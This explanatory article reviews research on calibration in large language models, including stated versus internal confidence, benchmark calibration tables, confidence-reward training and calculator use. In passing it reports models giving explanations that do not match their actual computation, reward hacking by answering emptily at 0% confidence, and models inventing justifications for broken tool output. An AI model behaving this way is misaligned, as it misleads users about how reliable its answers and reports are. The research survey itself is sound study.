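*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* reports that a simple weighting of this kind can recover well-calibrated information about accuracy. Stated confidence follows a different weighting. The cosine similarity between the two was below 0.04, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The models therefore contained a usable estimate of their accuracy, but the confidence they stated hardly depended on it. The researchers greatly reduced calibration error by adjusting the activations during the run so that stated confidence matched the internal estimate.

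A classifier can also learn shortcuts, such as linking obscure people to wrong answers. It may then fail on questions unlike those it was trained on. When Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, its predictions partly carried over to new tasks but were less well calibrated there. Similar classifiers can predict whether a question calls for a tool.

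### Ten identical wrong answers

Suppose we ask a model ten times how many r's are in "strawberry" and it answers "two" every time. The semantic entropy is 0 and the agreement is 100%, but the answer is wrong.

The ten runs are good evidence about how the model answers. If its chance of answering "two" were below 74%, ten in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. But the runs add almost no evidence about the word itself, because the same network processed the same tokens each time. A hundred more runs would give a more precise estimate of the model's chance of answering "two", but the count would still be two.

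Repetition works well for unstable errors, which appear in some runs but not others. If a model answers "two" in 30% of runs and "three" in the rest, ten runs will include at least one "two" 97% of the time. Such errors are common even in leading models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind gave 18 models simple tasks in groups of four closely related prompts. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, and solved every group when one success in four attempts was enough. When every run had to succeed, they solved an average of 85.8% of groups. The prompts came from tasks that at least one leading model had already failed, so everyday questions should cause fewer failures.

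Farquhar and colleagues limit their claims to unstable errors, which they call confabulations. They don't expect semantic entropy to catch a falsehood that the model learned from its training text and repeats consistently. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of research on how models assess themselves, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) cite work by Simhi and colleagues that found high-certainty hallucinations across models and tasks.

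Token probabilities don't reveal that the consistent answer "two" is wrong either, since a model that always gives an answer must assign it a high probability. The model might state low confidence, but nothing guarantees that it will. A classifier is more likely to catch the error, because it is trained using the correct answers. If its training data included many miscounted words with repeated letters, it could assign low confidence even when ten runs agree. A record of past results is a cruder way to correct for such errors. If unanimous letter counts have been right only 70% of the time, confidence in the next one should be about 70%.

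Without such records, a different method, such as spelling the word out, is a better test than repeating the question.

### How well calibrated current models are

ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, exact words from well-known texts, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% each time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

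A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, had a Brier score of 0.105, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's. But the Brier score also rewards accuracy, and Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the volunteer. Giving the best single confidence level for every question would have scored a(1 − a), where a is accuracy, which is 0.143 for Gemini and 0.208 for the volunteer. Gemini's actual confidence figures improved on that score by 28%, and the volunteer's by about half. The volunteer was therefore better at separating right answers from wrong ones, although one person is weak evidence for comparing models with people.

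The results are much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The exam's calibration error resembles the ECE but squares each group's gap before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count more. In late November 2026, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard listed errors between 20 and 57 percentage points for nine of the ten most accurate models, and no figure for the tenth. The table combines the leaderboard's scores with model names from Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*. Its last column gives the approximate error of a model with the same accuracy that always states 100% confidence.

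| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate entry | 54.8 | 39 | 45 |
| Second most accurate entry | 46.5 | 20 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6 | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 4.4 | 80 | 96 |

When the test first appeared, models had calibration errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10%. The error has since fallen partly because models get more answers right, which lowers it even for a model that always reports 100% confidence. On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in August 2025, the most accurate model got 25.3% right and had an error of 50, which was 25 points lower than if it had always reported 100% confidence. The leader in November 2026 has a lower error, 39, but this is only 6 points lower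 than constant 100% confidence would give at its accuracy. For the second most accurate entry, the difference is 34 points, so high accuracy and much better calibration can go together.

Good calibration on one set of questions evidently doesn't guarantee good calibration on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had one of the best scores in *ConfidenceBench* but is almost always certain of its answers on this exam. Claude Opus 4.6, the other leader in *ConfidenceBench*, had an error of 46 points on the exam, according to an earlier version of the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

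The exam may also exaggerate overconfidence. It includes only questions that several leading models had failed, which favours questions that invite confident mistakes. FutureHouse, a research organization, also estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answer key for the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong, so it appears overconfident.

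A model's confidence can be somewhat informative even on unsolved problems, which have no answer key. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. They excluded 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. The stated probabilities distinguished the conjectures it settled from those it did not with an AUROC of 0.714, where chance is 0.5. Ranking problems by the model's confidence could help researchers decide which to try first, but that confidence is too weak a signal to replace checking a proof.

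### What a model can report about its own workings

A model can also explain how it reached an answer, and a good explanation might seem to justify more confidence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compared such an explanation with the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced which activations influenced one another as the model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, another calculated its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together they gave 95.

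When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The sum was right, but the explanation didn't match the computation, probably because the model learned to explain addition from human explanations and learned to perform it separately, through training on prediction. An explanation given after an answer is therefore weak evidence of how the model found it. Steps written before the answer are different because the model uses them as input, but they may not show everything that influenced the result.

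The same study found a signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku related to the limits of the model's knowledge. A set of activations that leads the model to decline to answer is on by default when someone asks a question. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates a "known entity" signal that switches this set off. With the invented name Michael Batkin, the set stayed on, and Claude answered that it didn't know which sport he played. When the researchers activated the "known entity" signal for Batkin, Claude answered that he played chess.

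However, a model can recognize a name without knowing the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. The researchers suggest that recognizing his name suppressed the model's refusal, even though it couldn't recall his papers. Their method uses a simplified copy of the model and gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

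*The Validation Gap* (2025) shows a similar separation between doing arithmetic and checking it. The researchers gave small open models worked solutions containing errors, such as 5 + 8 = 16 followed by a final answer of 16. The models could all compute the sums themselves with 100% accuracy, but had difficulty detecting such errors. They checked the solutions in their middle layers, before the correct sum was fully available, and relied on whether the numbers in the text matched, so a solution with 16 in both places looked consistent.

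When the researchers made the computed sum available for the check, the models detected many more of these errors. The models had therefore failed to use information they already had. The finding comes from small models and simple sums, and larger models may connect the two steps better.

Some evidence suggests that models can observe a little of their internal state. In Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the activation pattern of a concept into Claude Opus 4.1 and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Under the best conditions, the model identified the concept about 20% of the time. This doesn't yet make self-reports a dependable check, because the success rate is low and detecting an inserted pattern is a different task from noticing a miscounted letter.

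### Correcting answers without outside feedback

If a model can't reliably tell which of its answers are wrong, asking it to review them can lower its accuracy. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 answer problems from GSM8K, look for mistakes in its answers, and answer again. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. They attribute earlier, more favourable results to experiments that used the correct answers, which a user normally wouldn't have, to decide when the model should stop revising.

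Suppose a model has accuracy a, and that a review fixes a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − a)f − as.

If a model is 95.5% accurate, a review that makes 5% of its right answers wrong loses 4.8 percentage points, while fixing every wrong answer would gain only 4.5. More accurate models therefore have to be more selective about which answers they revise.

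There is better evidence that newer reasoning models can correct themselves. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that a forerunner of its R1 model began to stop and re-examine its steps during reinforcement learning, without being shown how. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui inserted errors into solutions and tested 14 open models without such training. On average, they failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when a user presented them. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced these failures by 89.3%. The models could correct the errors but seldom started to do so on their own, and training that rewards correct final answers can teach them to start.

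More reasoning also helped calibration in *ConfidenceBench*, up to a point. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort. In *Humanity's First Exam*, extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols, and 73% of the wrong answers occurred in visual perception. The survey by Liu and colleagues reports that reflection can raise accuracy, but it also cites Lu and colleagues, who found that reasoning models hallucinate with high confidence and reinforce their errors as they reflect.

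The difference may be whether the review produces new evidence. A model can get new evidence by spelling out a word, but not by re-examining a birthday it never learned.

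## Training a model to admit doubt

A model that never learned a person's birthday can still learn to state low confidence in its guess. It may already have much of the information it needs to do this. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* found a usable estimate of accuracy in the activations of models whose stated confidence hardly depended on it. Developers can try to connect stated confidence to this internal estimate with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely, so the result depends on how the outputs are scored.

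### Why the usual reward favours guessing

The standard reward for training reasoning models is 1 point for a right final answer and 0 for anything else. A wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that the best guess always has this advantage, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because at least one of them must have some chance of being right. The reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a wrong answer given with 100% confidence scores no lower than one given with doubt.

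Most tests of finished models also reward guessing over admitting doubt. Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four well-known leaderboards, and only WildBench, which grades replies to real user requests, gives any credit for "I don't know". Even WildBench may score "I don't know" below a wrong answer, because its grading instructions suggest 3 or 4 points out of 10 for an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 for a fair one that contains factual errors.

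On SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and left the rest unanswered. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks o4-mini higher, although it made more than three times as many errors.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a reward that also depends on confidence. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

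z − (q − z)²,

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier penalty for a single answer. At 100% confidence, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. At 50%, they earn 0.75 and lose 0.25. At 0%, both earn nothing.

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The average number of points for correctness is p. Subtracting the penalty gives an expected reward of

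p² − (q − p)².

For any answer the model chooses, the reward is highest when q equals p, because the second term is then zero. The remaining term, p², increases with p, so the model also gets a higher reward by choosing its most likely answer.

Suppose a model's reasoning about "strawberry" leaves a 60% chance that the count is three and a 30% chance that it is two. Answering "three" at 60% confidence scores 0.36 on average, and answering "two" at 30% scores 0.09. Overstating the confidence lowers the average score, to 0.20 for "three" at 100%.

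The point for a correct answer is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, the model would lose 0.24 on average by answering "three" with 60% confidence, but nothing by answering "seventeen" with 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the penalty alone, its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence.

Some penalties for bad confidence fail even when the model also gets a point for a correct answer. The logarithmic penalty is also lowest on average when q equals p, but it has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, a model that reports its true chance earns less than zero on average whenever that chance is below about 65%, so it does better to give a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence, which earns zero. Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a small game where the model had to predict which of five options would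 come up next. The model almost always gave an invalid answer at 0% confidence under the logarithmic penalty, but under the Brier penalty it made real predictions and got 34.4% right. On ordinary questions, training with the logarithmic penalty didn't cause this problem, and accuracy was only a few points lower than with RLCR.

### What the training achieved

Damani and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where answering requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They trained another version on 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers. For comparison, they also trained models on the same questions with the usual 1/0 reward and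 then asked these models for their confidence.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, 1/0 reward | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE before training | ECE, 1/0 reward | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Maths | Maths | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Maths | Five other sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

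On the kind of questions they were trained on, RLCR models were about as accurate as the others and much better calibrated. The 1/0 reward also lowered the ECE on these questions, but only because accuracy rose. The model trained with that reward had an ECE of 0.37 at 63.0% accuracy, which is what a model gets by stating 100% confidence every time, and it came close to doing that. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. RLCR raised the AUROC to 0.69.

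RLCR's Brier score of 0.21 is still far from perfect. A model with 62.1% accuracy could score 0.235 by giving every answer 62.1% confidence. Most of the improvement over the 1/0 reward therefore came from lowering overall confidence to match accuracy, and a smaller part came from giving correct answers more confidence than wrong ones.

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of doubts did. Prompting the 1/0 model to write such an analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its ECE was 0.09, and it used less than half as many tokens.

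Rewarding abstention was less effective. Damani and colleagues gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. When they later required it to answer every question and state its confidence, its ECE was 0.31. They suggest that this reward teaches a model to judge only whether its chance of being right is above 50%, whereas RLCR teaches it to report the chance itself.

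A separate classifier trained to judge the 1/0 model's answers did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07. On maths, it matched RLCR and had a higher AUROC. It did worse than RLCR on unfamiliar questions, and it requires running a second large model.

### Unfamiliar questions

The averages for unfamiliar questions hide large differences between sets. These are the results for the models trained on HotpotQA:

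| Question set | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, 1/0 reward | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 |

RLCR helped most where the model was often wrong, but it made calibration worse on CommonsenseQA. Damani and colleagues point out that the 1/0 model looked well calibrated there only by coincidence, because it was always very confident and the questions were easy. Still, the RLCR model had a calibration error of 0.30. Since 91.3% of its answers were right, overconfidence could explain little of that error, so the model must have been mostly underconfident.

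The figures are consistent with a model whose average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA. That difference of about 15 percentage points is in the right direction but far too small, because the model's accuracy differed by 79 points between the two sets. A user who accepted only answers with at least 75% confidence would reject many correct answers to the easy questions.

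The model's confidence in different answers to the same question could also be inconsistent. When a question has only one right answer, the confidence figures for the model's different answers should add up to no more than 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on unfamiliar questions.

Damani and colleagues tried to improve the maths model by training it, before reinforcement learning, on 500 examples with analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. This gave the best calibration on maths, but accuracy on unfamiliar questions dropped to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the space for the final answer. Adding an instruction not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%. Confidence training can evidently affect other behaviour, so developers need to retest a model's ordinary performance afterwards.

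### When confidence doesn't move

The method doesn't always work. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several attempts to train Qwen3-14B with a similar reward on TriviaQA questions. In the longest run, of 437 steps, average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The runs involved little tuning, so they don't show that the reward can't work on this model. Supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate target outputs, brought the same starting model to an ECE of 0.031.

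*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points to a likely reason. These experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each question, compares each response's reward with the group's average, and makes the above-average responses more likely. GRPO can therefore learn only from confidence figures that the model already produces. If every response to a question states 92%, GRPO can't learn that 40% would have earned a higher reward, and the rewards differ only by whether the answer is right.

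Damani and colleagues may have met the same difficulty in their tests. RLCR lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE on HotpotQA only to 0.23, compared with 0.03 for the older Qwen2.5-7B. A developer whose model always states high confidence may need to teach it a wider range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning can select among them.

### Later rewards

RLCR scores each confidence figure against a single result, either 0 or 1. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, estimating that figure takes many such results. Several methods from 2026 give the model a more informative target.

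*Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) sets the target for stated confidence as the share of right answers in a group of responses to the same question. If six of ten responses are right, all ten get the highest reward for stating 60%. This target is less noisy, but it is the same for right and wrong answers. A response that counts two r's in "strawberry" gets the same 60% target as one that counts three, so the model learns which questions are hard but not which of its answers to distrust.

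Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, derive the target from how much the model's answers vary. They sample several answers to each question and calculate an entropy from how similar the answers are in meaning. Using questions with known answers, they fit a curve that converts this entropy into a probability of being wrong. They then give the model the question with an answer it has already produced, and reward it more the closer its stated uncertainty is to that probability. Because the answer is fixed before this training step, the confidence reward can't make the answer worse. After training, the model needs to produce only one answer and one confidence estimate, without repeated sampling.

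They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which comes from Google searches, and tested it on GSM8K as the unfamiliar task:

| Method | ECE, familiar questions | AUROC, familiar questions | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, with written reasoning | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Brier reward for confidence only | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
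| Entropy-based reward | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

The entropy-based reward gave much better calibration than the Brier reward, but it did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better. Its advantage on GSM8K therefore came from the model's overall confidence being closer to its accuracy on those problems. That may not carry over to other tasks, as RLCR's results on CommonsenseQA showed, and Jenane and colleagues tested only one model and one unfamiliar dataset. Like repeated sampling, the method also misses errors that a model makes consistently, so a model that always counts two r's would learn to state low uncertainty about that count.

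*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) keeps RLCR's reward and also asks the model for a separate confidence in its reasoning. The model loses points if its two confidence figures differ when the answer is right, or if it was confident in its reasoning when the answer is wrong. This is meant to discourage high confidence in an answer when the model reports low confidence in the reasoning behind it.

With these additions, a model no longer gets the highest expected reward by stating its exact chance of being right. At the default settings, a model with a 50% chance of being right does best by stating about 47%. This small bias helps with overconfident models but would hurt one that is already too cautious.

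Lee and Lee trained models on maths problems and tested them on six sets of other questions. On those sets, Qwen2.5-7B's ECE was 0.50 with the 1/0 reward, 0.20 with RLCR and 0.16 with RL-ARC. Its accuracy was 47.3% with RL-ARC and 46.0% with RLCR, but its AUROC was 0.54 with both, barely better than chance. Qwen3-8B's AUROC was higher, at 0.69 with RL-ARC and 0.66 with RLCR.

As a control, Lee and Lee randomly shuffled the RL-ARC model's confidence figures among the questions, which destroyed any link between a figure and its answer. The ECE on unfamiliar questions rose only from 0.16 to 0.19, still slightly better than RLCR's. They conclude that the gains don't come solely from a different spread of confidence figures. The 0.03 difference supports this, but most of the fall from 0.50 to 0.16 could have come from the model being less confident overall.

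AUROC therefore matters at least as much as calibration error to someone deciding which answers to check. None of these methods has solved the problem of picking out wrong answers on unfamiliar tasks, and all the experiments used models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems.

### Telling the model how a test is scored

Developers won't adopt better training rewards if those rewards make models look worse on leaderboards. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested this problem and a possible solution on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. As a check against errors, each model answered every question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. The system returned the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise.

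The published scores allow an estimate of how often each model was right, was wrong or gave no answer when the prompt didn't mention scoring. Because of rounding, these estimates may be off by a point or two.

| Model | Right / wrong / no answer, without the check | Right / wrong / no answer, with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
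| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude. It couldn't catch questions where a model gave the same wrong answer twice. It also discarded some right answers, which lowered accuracy for all four models.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. They told the models what share of full credit a model would get for abstaining. Offering 75% credit, for example, sets the same 75% confidence threshold as a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer. The table gives average scores per question, first without the check and then with it.

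| Model | No penalty, rule hidden | No penalty, rule stated | 1-point penalty, rule hidden | 1-point penalty, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

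When the rule was stated, the check improved every score, including plain accuracy. But the researchers changed the check for plain accuracy, because abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty. When the model's two answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of abstaining. Gemini's rise from 0.71 to 0.73 in plain accuracy therefore shows a small benefit from choosing between two answers, not from abstaining.

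Models changed their behaviour when told the rule, which is the stronger evidence for stating it. With a 1-point penalty, stating the rule raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 without any check. GPT-5-mini also stopped abstaining when told to make its best guess, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction. A cautious model can therefore compete on accuracy if the test makes clear that guessing is acceptable.

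The models didn't adjust enough, though. Larger penalties made the models abstain more in all but one case, but without the check, all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, worse than if they had never answered.

### Whether models abstain in practice

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests with hidden rules have the advantage of being closer to ordinary use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how sure they want it to be. Such tests could also measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be. Their examples are a made-up meaning for an acronym, which does little harm, and an overstated capacity limit for an elevator, which could do a lot.

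The results with hidden rules are therefore the better guide to everyday behaviour, and they differ greatly between models. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the SimpleQA questions and GPT-5-mini on almost two-thirds, while Gemini 3 Pro answered nearly all of them. Gemini was also the most accurate of the four models in the main experiment, so it gave fewer wrong answers than Grok 4, which also rarely abstained and got almost half the questions wrong. SimpleQA questions are about obscure facts, and these models would have less reason to abstain on everyday questions.

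A developer can state a threshold in the instructions that accompany every question, so that users don't have to. This may help with large models, but the small models in Moon's experiments hardly responded to a stated threshold.

A model can avoid this problem by stating its confidence. If it reports 60%, readers can apply their own thresholds, so the model doesn't need information about how serious an error would be. Kalai and colleagues object that some users ignore warnings of low confidence, and that in many applications it would be better to withhold the answer. A filter like the one Terven and colleagues tested can withhold these answers, provided the model is well calibrated on that kind of question.

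### Doubt without the missing fact

Confidence training can make a model's errors easier to spot without making them rarer. On SimpleQA, Qwen2.5-7B answered 13.5% of questions correctly before training, 12.4% after training with the 1/0 reward and 12.1% after RLCR. The calibration error after RLCR was less than half that after training with the 1/0 reward.

Kalai and colleagues describe the extreme case of a model that gives only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence. Its calibration error is zero, but it is useless as a source of answers.

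Accurate confidence can raise accuracy when a model answers a question correctly in only some runs. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence, which gave better results than a simple majority vote. But voting can't produce the right answer if none of the samples contains it.

In one of their SimpleQA examples, the question is who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The model trained with the 1/0 reward named Laurence C. Smith and stated 100% confidence. The RLCR model wrote that it would need to look up the winner on the society's website, then named David W. Schiedek with 25% confidence. Both answers are wrong; the winner was Annick Bricaud. The RLCR model's low confidence gives the reader good reason to check its answer, but the reader still has to find the correct name in another source.

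## Attaching calculators, code and spell checkers

Training can teach a model to doubt a wrong answer without teaching it the right one. For sums, letter counts and other questions with fixed rules, a computing tool can supply the right answer. The model then only has to put the question into a form the tool accepts and report the result, though it can make mistakes at either step.

### From question to answer

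A language model produces text and can't run a program itself, so other software has to do that. Suppose a user asks how many r's are in "strawberry", and the model has access to Python:

1. The model writes a request for the tool, in a format that it learned in training or that the developer's instructions describe.
2. It turns the question into code: `"strawberry".count("r")`.
3. The surrounding software detects the request, pauses the model and runs the code, which returns 3.
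4. The software adds the 3 to the text. The model continues from there and tells the user that there are three r's.

Python works on letters rather than tokens, so it doesn't have the model's difficulty with counting. The model still has to spell the word, which is much easier. Kartones' *LLMs can't count reliably* compares this to a person who has forgotten how to calculate integrals but can type them into a scientific calculator.

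Developers could train the model to count instead. In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025), models with extra training on counting r's also improved somewhat at counting a's and m's. But according to the paper, an ordinary program does the job much more efficiently.

A word problem takes more translation. Suppose Anna has a box of strawberries, eats 6, gives half of the rest to her brother and has 15 left. To find how many she started with, the model has to write an equation such as

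(x − 6)/2 = 15.

A program solves this and returns 36. But the model might write x/2 − 6 = 15, which describes someone who gave away half the box before eating 6. The program would solve that equation just as reliably and return 42.

### What the program guarantees

The program guarantees that 42 solves the equation it received, but not that the equation fits the story. Putting 42 back into the equation wouldn't expose the mistake, because 42/2 − 6 is 15. The answer has to be checked against the original question. If Anna eats 6 of 42 strawberries, 36 remain, and half of those is 18, not 15.

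Letter counts can fail in the same way. `"Rory".count("r")` returns 1 because it skips the capital, though most people would count two. Lowercasing the name first gives 2, but that would be wrong for a user who wanted only the lowercase r's. If the model shortens "strawberry" to "berry", the program returns 2 instead of 3.

The program's rules can also differ from what the user expects. Python gives 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004 because it stores most decimal fractions only approximately. A model that copies this number exactly still gives a slightly wrong sum.

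### How often each step fails

In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave three models a calculator and 2,500 school maths questions based on GSM8K. Most of the questions contained added material, such as background information or confusingly similar people and objects. The researchers labelled each wrong answer by its main symptom. The table shows the share of all questions that had each symptom.

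| Failure | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few successful calls to finish the calculation | 28.0% | 16.9% | 11.9% |
| Reliance on irrelevant information | 11.2% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| A coherent but wrong plan | 7.8% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Correct final result from the tool, wrong answer | 0.4% | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| All errors, including rarer kinds | 47.9% | 24.2% | 23.4% |

A wrong equation for Anna's strawberries would count as a wrong plan. Models made this kind of mistake much less often than they stopped before doing all the necessary calculations.

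The figures for unused results are low partly because the calculator seldom produced the final answer. When Zhang and colleagues made the tool return the correct final answer every time, the models still got 10.8%, 6.6% and 17.8% of the questions wrong. In the two Qwen models, most of these errors came from failing to use or report the tool's answer.

A model may also override a correct tool result in favor of its own reasoning. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = ½x² − 9. The square of the distance is x² + (½x² − 9)², which has a minimum of 17 at x² = 16. The model's own reasoning led to 18, and it gave that answer even though its code had returned 17.

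Xu and colleagues used a language model to audit more than 32,000 solutions by models trained to use Python for maths. In 40% to 60% of the wrong solutions, the model's reasoning conflicted with the tool's result, and in more than half of those conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. Ignoring a correct tool result accounted for at least 15% of errors for each of four models on each of four datasets.

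They then had software read the token probabilities of the code each model wrote. If the probabilities were high, the software prompted the model to accept the result; otherwise it prompted the model to reconsider its reasoning and code. Average accuracy across five sets of maths problems rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points in the eight models they tested.

Telling a model always to trust the tool would cause a different problem, because the tool can be wrong. *Tools Fail* (2024) gave models a deliberately broken calculator, and they tended to copy its wrong output and invent a justification, even though they could have used their own answer.

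### How small losses add up

Here is an example with invented figures. A model calls its calculator on 95% of questions. When it does, it provides the right input 98% of the time, and it uses the result of a right input correctly 99% of the time. On questions where it doesn't call the calculator, it is right 70% of the time. If every mishandled call leads to a wrong answer, the overall accuracy is

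0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.70 ≈ 0.957.

The calculator never makes a mistake, but 4.3% of the answers are still wrong. Wrong inputs to the calculator account for 1.9 percentage points of this, questions answered without it for 1.5, and misused results for 0.9.

If the model would answer 70% of all the questions correctly without a calculator, the calculator adds almost 26 percentage points. But if it would answer 98% correctly unaided, the calculator would lower its overall accuracy to 97.1%, because only 97.0% of its calls would lead to the right answer. A tool helps only when the model is more likely to use it correctly than to get the answer right without it.

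Zhang and colleagues found a much larger loss of this kind. They separated the effects of the format, the calls and the calculator by adding them one at a time:

| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, no tool | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
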